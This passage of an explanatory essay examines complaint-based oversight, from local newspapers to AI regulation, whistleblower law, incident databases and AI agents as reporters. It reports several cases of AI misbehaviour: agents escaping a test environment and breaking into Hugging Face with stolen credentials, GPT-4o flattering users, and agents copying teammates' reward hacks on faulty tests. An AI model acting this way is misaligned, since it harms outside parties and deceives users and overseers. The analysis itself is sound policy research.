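The Craigslist result also shows how precarious the funding was. Advertisements for used cars and apartments had helped pay for scrutiny of local employers, and nobody was obliged to replace that money when the advertisers left. The number of American newspapers fell from 7,325 in 2005 to 4,490 in 2025, according to a Northwestern University survey reported by Fortune (2025).

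Closures have since accelerated. Nearly three papers a week closed over the following year, according to the Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), and 26 more counties became "news deserts", which have no locally based source of news. The country now has 238 such counties out of about 3,100. A 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois has essentially no local journalism. New websites have not filled the gap, because almost all of them are in metropolitan areas, according to the Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025).

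The estimate from those 33 closures does not necessarily apply to every lost newspaper, because all 33 were dailies and most American newspapers are weeklies, which often have only a few reporters. However, Heese and colleagues found the effect mainly in counties with few local papers, and a county that becomes a news desert has lost its last one.

### Competing for attention

Even when reporters know about a problem, other news can crowd it out. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates, a month after the massacre at Columbine High School. The American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people.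 Two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which made its victims eligible for relief.

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether this pair of storms was typical. They studied 5,212 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about a tenth of them, and about a fifth received US relief. They measured competing news by whether the Olympics were on and by how long each day's broadcasts spent on their top three stories. On the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, broadcasts spent an average of 16 and a half minutes on those stories.

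A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief than one at another time, and it needed about three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief. Coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 points, with a wide margin of error, for disasters that the networks would cover only when little else was happening. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because the worst disasters would have received relief anyway and many small ones would not have received it even with coverage.

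This is strong evidence that coverage matters, since the Olympics don't affect how deadly foreign storms are. The result also held when Eisensee and Strömberg left out the most politically charged Games, which might themselves have distracted officials.

The study can't show how coverage affected relief decisions. An ambassador in India presumably knew about a storm that had killed 278 people, so the broadcast probably added pressure rather than information. Viewers may have lobbied for relief, or officials may have wanted good publicity. The study also recorded only whether a disaster received any relief, not how much it received or how much the relief helped.

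The networks covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic disaster that killed one. That ratio is a rough statistical extrapolation, but the bias is clearly large. Location also mattered. A disaster in Africa had to kill about 45 times as many people as a comparable one in Europe to be as likely to get coverage.

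Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million articles published since 2016 by news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Any record compiled from news reports, including databases of AI incidents, will tend to have the same bias towards sudden and dramatic events.

The economist Amartya Sen argued that a free press would push governments to prevent famines but do less about chronic hunger, which is less dramatic. Even foreign famines were not dramatic enough for American television. The Indian results were probably more encouraging because the readers lived in the states where the harvests failed. A local outlet can profitably cover a slow local problem that a national broadcaster would ignore, another reason national news is a poor substitute for a local paper.

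### Fake alarms

Fake complaints use up attention that could go to real ones. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student used automated software to submit more than 7 million of the fake comments.

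AI makes it easy to give each fake comment its own wording. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the federal government received on the proposal. In a test, people did no better than chance at telling such comments from real ones. Weiss told the government which comments were fake, but someone trying to mislead it would not have. Today's models also write far better than the one he used.

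Fake tips do damage even if nobody believes them, because someone has to check them. Suppose a newspaper receives 100 tips a year, of which 10 are true, and has time to investigate 20. If it can't tell beforehand which are true, it will find two real stories a year on average. If 400 convincing fakes arrive as well, it will find an average of one every two and a half years. A congressional office that relies on letters from constituents has the same problem.

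The newspaper could give priority to people it knows and people willing to meet a reporter. That would keep out most of the fakes, but also some frightened employees who have real evidence and want to stay anonymous.

Fakes also help guilty delegates, because people who have seen many of them are more likely to believe a delegate who calls a true accusation fake. This makes the trusted news outlets that Cameron and Gordon emphasize even more valuable, but residents of a news desert no longer have a local outlet.

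### When no story appears

Like a challenger's silence, the lack of a news story is more reassuring when a story would have been likely if there were a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a factory is illegally dumping waste, and that the local newspaper never prints a false accusation.

| | Chance of a story within a year if the factory is dumping | Chance that the factory is dumping if no story appears |
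|---|---|---|
| Local paper in a quiet year | 50% | 5% |
| Local paper in a year when other news crowds out half of such stories | 25% | 8% |
| No local paper | 0% | 10% |

If losing the paper also makes dumping 10% more common, in line with the rough estimate from the closures, the last figure becomes 11%. A regulator that has heard nothing about two factories should then consider the one without a local paper about twice as likely to be dumping as the one whose paper reported nothing that year. If it can inspect only one, it should choose the factory without a paper. A regulator that waits for bad headlines will instead inspect factories in places that still have one.

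A lack of news reports is also stronger evidence against some harms than against others. If a plant had exploded, even a distant broadcaster would probably have reported it, but waste could seep into a well for years without making the news.

Sometimes an accusation, such as one against a factory, spreads widely online but no established outlet repeats it. A newspaper's silence is some evidence against the accusation if it has reporters nearby who have had time to check, but almost none if the nearest reporter is 100 miles away and has never heard of the factory.

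## Alarms about AI developers

Governments mostly leave the testing of AI models to the companies that develop them, so the government is the principal and the developer is the delegate. People who live near a factory may notice that it is dumping waste, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can see how it trains and tests its models.

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Lawmakers had already set up several alarms for such events, and the attack tested some of them.

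### Developers' reports about themselves

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
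- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These definitions leave out a lot. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone may not fit any of the first three definitions, and lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack fits the fourth.

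The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's similar law allows 72 hours for ordinary reports.

When a developer reports on itself, it may have to disclose information that embarrasses it. Lupia and McCubbins counted such reports as fire alarms, but a delegate needs a reason to make them. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $2 million in delays and lost customers, and that there is a 30% chance of someone else exposing it. The expected fine for hiding the incident is at most $300,000, so the fine alone would not make the developer report it. A scandal over the concealment might cost the developer far more than the fine, but only if someone else can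 expose it. Self-reporting therefore works best when third parties might also complain.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and sued it in November 2026. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. These are allegations, and OpenAI may have had legal grounds for withholding material. But if an attorney general with subpoena powers has trouble finding out how many incidents there were, it will be harder still for an office that waits for developers' reports.

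The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will learn little from them. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and the governor an annual summary, with the first due on January 1, 2027. The summary will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names. If it lists only a few incidents, legislators won't know whether developers had others they didn't report, or which companies reported none.

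### Complaints from outsiders

Members of the public can report incidents through the same online portal as developers, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. But the law requires the office to review developers' reports ("shall") and only allows it to review the public's ("may"). This priority is odd if the aim is to catch what developers leave out, though it may protect a small office from thousands of complaints about chatbots.

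The European Union's AI Act gives outsiders more ways to complain. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, while national authorities supervise most of the products built with them.

| Who raises the alarm | Who receives it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| The scientific panel, a group of independent experts | AI Office | The Commission may demand information or evaluate the model |
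| A downstream provider, which builds products on another company's model | AI Office | The Commission may investigate the alleged breach |
| Any person or organisation | Usually a national authority | The authority takes the complaint into account in its inspections |
| A whistleblower | A national authority or the AI Office | An investigation, with legal protection against retaliation |

The scientific panel comes closest to a neutral sentinel, because its members must be independent of the developers. It can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. The alert must give facts and reasons, but the Commission does not have to act on it. The panel can also raise the alarm only about things it can detect.

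A downstream provider that runs a model millions of times a day may notice faults that a few testers would miss. But it relies on the developer for access, so it has a reason to keep quiet about some real faults. If it also competes with the developer's own products, it has a reason to exaggerate others.

Ordinary people can complain to a national authority about any suspected breach, but the Act does not guarantee an investigation. Many of the duties they might want to enforce have also been slow to take effect. The rules for high-risk systems, which include some used in education and the courts, will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add that AI agents make it less clear whether the AI Office or a national authority is responsible, which could delay a response. A person harmed by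 an agent may not know whether the model, the product or the business using it was at fault.

The European Commission has a stronger sanction, since it can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

Outsiders can also go to court. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, November 2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings are public, so regulators learn little from the suit. They could learn more if it gets far enough for the court to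 order the companies to hand over documents. But private parties who sue under California's unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property, and it may be hard to base such a claim on a disaster that hasn't happened.

### Models that never leave the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines models that companies use only internally. When a company releases a model, customers report its faults, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and rivals look for weaknesses. A model that stays inside the company produces none of these signals, and outsiders can't complain about a model they don't know exists.

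Internal models may also be more dangerous than public ones. For some of their research, companies use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They can let internal models read private code, run programs on company servers and start training new models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described its model Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". A mistake in an internal model could therefore carry over into models the public later uses.

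The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test environment, where outsiders would normally have had nothing to notice. The agents affected Hugging Face only by breaking into its servers. Overseers who rely on outside complaints about internal models therefore have to wait until a model escapes its test environment.

SB 53 tries to fill this gap by requiring large developers to send the state confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. Kwon and Casper point out that the state gets no test data with the summaries and has no independent way to check them. The law also requires developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but it doesn't define the word.

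Timing is another problem. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more, yet the company may not have had to tell anyone, because it decides which changes are big enough to disclose.

Other laws have similar gaps. New York makes large developers register, so officials know whom to ask, but they don't learn which models each company uses internally. In the EU, developers must give regulators a detailed report on a model when they put it on the market. For a model used only inside the company, regulators mainly get a general description of its safety procedures. One bill in the US Congress would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

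### What the law protects insiders for saying

Employees are often the only people who could raise an alarm about an internal model. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

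The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who discovers a problem may not qualify. The threshold also excludes many serious dangers. For example, the law does not protect an employee who reports that a model could disable a hospital's computers and kill ten people, unless the developer has also broken SB 53.

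Federal proposals would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch consider it the strongest proposal in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). They argue that protecting only reports of illegal conduct is a poor fit for AI, because many of the worst risks are not yet illegal.

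In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own version. All three were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues described them on August 20. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

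The EU's rules protect current staff, former employees and contractors who report breaches of the AI Act, even if the breach doesn't threaten dozens of lives. But they may not protect people who report a danger that breaks no rule. Grassley's bill would close that gap in the United States.

### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied past whistleblowers to learn what would encourage people in AI to come forward. They drew 30 cases at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. They used interviews and news reports to establish what each whistleblower did and why.

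| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, perhaps among others | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
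| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harmed their careers | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The ranges are there because the evidence was unclear in some cases. Half of the whistleblowers reported to their own organisation first, but most eventually went to someone outside it. An internal channel like the one SB 53 requires is therefore probably useful as a first step, but employees also need a way to report outside the organisation.

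Beri and Baker acknowledge the sample's limits. It includes only well-known people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show what stopped others from speaking. Well-known whistleblowers are also less likely to be anonymous. The high share of insiders partly reflects the choice to start from lists of whistleblowers. Dyck and colleagues, who started from corporate frauds, found a much smaller share.

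Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any fine, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC pays 10% to 30%, and they suggest a higher share for AI unless the fines are already large enough. California's fines are too small. If the state paid rewards, 30% of its maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. For someone with that much at stake, a guaranteed reward of $300,000 would not make up for a more than 15% chance of losing the equity. Most of the 30 whistleblowers had moral motives and few could expect a reward, so money isn't always necessary. But it might persuade some people who would otherwise keep quiet.

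### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the company, an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details.

The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak reported being told that the reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, had carefully removed sensitive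 details before sharing material. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing the messages and the policies. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern. The case therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI punishes people for speaking about safety.

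The dismissals may still discourage others from speaking openly. The researchers said they feared communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement at the company. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong have a reason to tell outside evaluators less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce that effect by explaining which kinds of disclosure it forbids.

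The dispute also exposes a gap in SB 53, which protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators or journalists. An employee who thinks a developer is misleading its evaluators would be safer reporting it to the Attorney General than to the evaluators, even though the evaluators might understand the problem faster.

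If an employee covered by the law sues, the rules of proof are fairly generous. The employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These rules help only employees who made a protected report.

### Why alarms may not be enough

Trade secrets make complaints about AI developers hard to check, because rivals and other informed parties can't see most of the evidence. California law requires officials to consider trade secrets and security carefully when they pass incident reports to the legislature or other agencies. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a public report on how a model broke into a server could help someone repeat the attack. Developers may also be more candid if they know competitors won't read their reports. But the secrecy also means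 that a few officials have to judge the reports with little outside help.

Another objection is that an AI whistleblower office would get more bad tips than it could handle, especially if it paid rewards. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Its 30 to 50 tip-readers would have had roughly 500 to 830 tips each. A tip that earns no award is not necessarily false, and some awards come years after the tip. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little harm to compliance if they rarely lead to penalties. They are right about companies' incentives, but someone still has to read the tips, which is why they also want the office to be well staffed.

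The strongest objection is that an alarm may come after the damage. In the cases Beri and Baker studied where wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. A developer can train and replace several models in that time. Some alarms can come before any harm, however. SB 53 already covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, even if no one has been hurt, and an employee can report a danger as soon as it is visible. But someone in the company has to notice it. METR has told Congress that many leading developers mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or rely on written instructions to restrain them. Employees at such a company may not notice a problem unless the monitoring system flags it.

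### Independent examiners as patrols

Examiners who test models without waiting for complaints could find some of these problems earlier. They could also see confidential evidence without publishing it and check whether a developer's summaries are accurate. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

Suppose a developer uses 20 models internally, and one has a dangerous fault that nobody has reported. An examiner tests five models at random each quarter, and a test of the faulty model finds the fault 60% of the time. The chance of finding it is 15% in any quarter and about 48% over a year. If an employee's tip narrows the search to five models that include the faulty one, the chance in the first quarter rises to 60%. Insiders who can speak freely are therefore even more useful to an examiner than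 to a regulator who never visits.

California has started to build such a system. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In November 2026, experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

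The recommendations would strengthen alarms too. They would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, require developers to report more kinds of incidents, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give the state a rough indication of how heavily they rely on internal models. Starting December 7, legislators can introduce bills based on the recommendations.

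A bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026 proposes audits of the leading AI developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

Independent examiners have their own reason to go easy on a developer that hires them, because it can hire someone more agreeable next time. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Under the November recommendations, the state could license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors to developers itself.

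If the state assigned examiners, developers could no longer choose their own, but examiners could still be tempted to avoid offending companies that might later hire them. Leaver's electricity regulators had this incentive when they would soon need new jobs. Few people have the skills to examine AI developers, and AI companies want to hire them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, lists one contributor who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser who has since joined OpenAI, though that doesn't mean the report was biased.

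Examiners might also give false reassurance. A developer that passes an examination in March can point to the result in June, after it has changed the model. Ziosi and colleagues accept that developers hold much of the expertise, and favour letting them design their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* outlined this approach in 2025, before SB 53 became law. For models that change every day, verifiers would need repeated access to the models and to records of how they behaved, as well as the developer's account of them.

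## Alarms about AI systems in use

Once a company releases a model, far more people see what it does than the company could employ. The AI system itself is then the delegate. Its principal is either the user who gives it a task or the developer, who decides how it should behave and can change it. Alarms can come from users, outsiders, incident databases and other AI systems. These sources cover different parts of what the system does, and the reasons for reporting differ too.

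### Users who like the mistake

Users see the answers they get and readily complain about ones that annoy them, but they are much less likely to complain about a mistake that pleases them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that led GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, to flatter users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

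OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Staff monitored how people were using the model and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Meanwhile, public criticism was growing. VentureBeat (2025) reported concern among users, AI experts and former executives, and The Decoder (2025) linked the rollback to complaints about the model's tone. The correction came within days. OpenAI credits both its own monitoring and user feedback, so public complaints may not have been decisive, but in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this".

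Users' feedback had also helped cause the problem. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Some expert testers raised an alarm before the launch, saying that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the small number of users who had tried the new version seemed to like it.

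An invented example shows how user ratings can mislead a developer. In 100 conversations where the user is mistaken, the old version of a model corrects 80 users and agrees with 20, while the new version corrects 40 and agrees with 60. If users give a thumbs-up to 10% of corrections and 20% of agreements, the old version gets 12 and the new one gets 16. The new version gets a third more thumbs-ups even though it misleads three times as many users.

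Experiments suggest that people prefer flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 1,604 people either read a chatbot's answer about an imaginary quarrel or discuss a real one with a chatbot. Some got a chatbot that took their side, and others got one that did not. People rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Those who were flattered also became more convinced that they were in the right.

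Ratings from ordinary use suggest the same thing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, but in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more approval than average. Some users regretted personal messages that Claude had written for them, but only after sending them.

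A flattered user is like one of Prendergast's clients, who never complain about a benefit they should not have received. The developer may not want complaints about flattery either, because flattery brings users back. This resembles the implicit collusion between a mayor and a taxpayers' group, in which both sides prefer silence. The GPT-4o update probably caused an outcry because its flattery was so crude, and a subtler version might have lasted much longer.

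Users report faults more reliably when the faults get in their way. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. To detect flattery, developers need tests that don't depend on what users like. OpenAI's launch process had no such test in April 2025. The company promised to add one, and to block launches over bad behaviour even when users' ratings were good.

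### People who never chose the system

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot about a real quarrel were less willing to apologise or make amends. The other person in the quarrel bore some of the harm but never saw the chatbot's answers. AI agents can affect outsiders more directly. A booking agent could cancel another passenger's trip, and an office agent could alter a record that colleagues rely on.

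Outsiders usually gain nothing from an AI agent's mistake, so they have good reason to complain about it. But they may not know that an agent was involved, or whom to ask about it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents, most of them about AI agents, to see what each made clear.

| What the document makes clear | Documents out of 63 |
|---|---|
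| How the system records or monitors the agent's actions | 37 |
| That the agent can affect third parties | 30 |
| When someone or something checks an action before it has consequences | 6 |
| How to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| How a person can challenge an action and get a review | 1 |

The only document that clearly described a way to challenge an AI was about AI design in general, not a working agent. These figures don't show how many agents in use lack such safeguards. Companies may have complaints procedures that their public documents leave out, many of the research papers had other aims, and the study relied mainly on one person's judgement. Still, in these documents, more thought had evidently gone into recording what an agent does than into helping people object to it.

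An outsider first needs to be told that an agent has acted. Shi and DiFranzo suggest telling affected people what the agent did, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. If the notice includes a reference number, the organisation can use its records to confirm a complaint that, for example, an agent cancelled a booking. The records may not show whether anyone had authorised the cancellation, so some complaints would still need an investigation.

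The right remedy depends on the harm. An office can restore an old version of a file but can't unsend a message. Someone who loses a non-refundable ticket needs compensation from an organisation that accepts responsibility. More detailed records would help people prove such claims but would also expose more private information about users and employees.

A few outsiders can find the evidence themselves. In July 2026 Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents and analysed it largely with its own AI tools, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system was responsible, five days before OpenAI revealed its models' involvement (Fortune, 2026). But a passenger whose booking an AI agent cancelled has no security team and might never learn that an agent was responsible.

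### From a harm to a database entry

Public incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems so that people can see patterns that no single victim could. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles, and had recorded 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. A similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to sort news reports and had recorded 9,218 incidents by then.

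*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps a harm must pass through to reach such a database. The table illustrates each step with a harm that could drop out there.

| Step | What has to happen | A harm that could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | A lender's model gives slightly worse terms to people in some postcodes |
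| Attribution | Someone recognises that an AI system failed | A rejected applicant blames the bank's staff |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | A user deletes a harmful conversation |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | A company settles a complaint on condition that nobody discusses it |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A small newspaper covers the case in a language the database rarely includes |
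| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Many small harms add up, but none of them counts as an incident |

The losses compound from step to step. A dramatic harm with a 90% chance of passing each step has a 53% chance of reaching the database, while a subtle one with a 50% chance at each step has a 1.6% chance. If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain about 34 times as many entries for the dramatic one.

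Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure one such gap. They looked at conversations in which people in the United States sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, while the researchers estimated about 4 million such conversations that year.

The comparison is rough. Three of the 12 entries covered broad patterns rather than single cases, and most of the 4 million conversations presumably led to nothing a newspaper would report. The estimate also applies OpenAI's figures about its own users to every major chatbot. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the database would still be missing nearly all of these conversations.

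The trend in the database is misleading too, because entries can rise while the risk per conversation falls. Matching entries rose sixfold, from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose by only about two thirds, from 2.4 million to about 4 million, while all conversations in which people sought this kind of support tripled from 4 million to 12 million. By these estimates, the share of such conversations that were harmful fell from about 60% to 33%. However, Mengesha and colleagues calculate a probability of only about 59% that use grew while the risk per conversation fell.

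Information is better for self-driving cars in the United States, because companies have to report certain crashes and the industry publishes estimates of miles driven. Reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. AI developers have to report far fewer kinds of harm, and few publish how much people use their systems for a particular purpose. Until they do, incident databases are more useful for showing that a kind of harm exists than for measuring how common it is.

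### Machines that report misconduct

An AI system could also report wrongdoing it comes across while working. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that AI agents should be able to do this, because they can process more evidence than people and may see things a company hides from its customers. One of their examples is the software that asks website visitors for permission to collect their data. Studies have found that some sites collect data without permission. The software could warn the company first and, if nothing changed, tell an auditor and eventually users and regulators.

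Slavkovik and colleagues propose rules to keep such reports from becoming "random snitching". A system would normally report to the company's compliance staff first, but in urgent cases it could go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator. It would need legitimate access to the evidence, and its claim would have to be consistent with reliable records. The system would report under a pseudonym, and only designated investigators could learn which system it was.

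Privacy is a serious objection. Many people would want a smart speaker to report a terrorist plot, but far fewer would want a smart house to call the police about a teenager smoking marijuana. Slavkovik and colleagues favour strong privacy at home and limit their proposed procedure to reports about the company that makes or runs the system.

A company that builds an AI system has little reason to make one that might report it. The company would have to pay for the feature and would lose some of the advantage it gets from knowing more than its customers. Attackers might also use the reporting channel to get at confidential data. An employee can leave and talk to a journalist, but the company can usually retrain an AI system, so a system that seldom reports its maker may only have learned not to.

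False reports are another problem, since an AI system can watch so much activity. Suppose AI systems carry out a million tasks, 10 of which involve serious misconduct, and report 90% of the misconduct and 0.1% of the innocent tasks. Investigators would receive 9 justified reports and about 1,000 others, so more than 99% of the reports would be false, a higher share than for burglar alarms. People might also trick a system into accusing someone, and it is unclear who would be liable for the damage.

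### When the sentinel is a copy of the delegate

Slavkovik and colleagues consider an AI agent's reports about other agents the hardest case to argue, because it is unclear how much one agent knows about another. But agents that work in teams often see each other's work, and what they see can change how they behave.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the faulty test. Some agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted each submission. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the 17 experiments.

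| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 7% |
| A team record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

In networks of 256 AI agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour also cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that a large team of AI agents will police itself, because the agents that see the cheating are also the most likely to join in, and an agent that copies a teammate's cheat is unlikely to report it.

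But the same model approved only 1 of 172 cheats when its job was to review the code. This may be because a cheat can help an agent finish its task, but approving one doesn't help a reviewer. The reviewer's role seems to matter more than its resemblance to the agent, at least for cheating that is visible in the code. On harder questions, a reviewer built on the same model may still share the agent's blind spots. If so, its approval adds little information, as when a second group of sentinels only repeats the first group's complaints.

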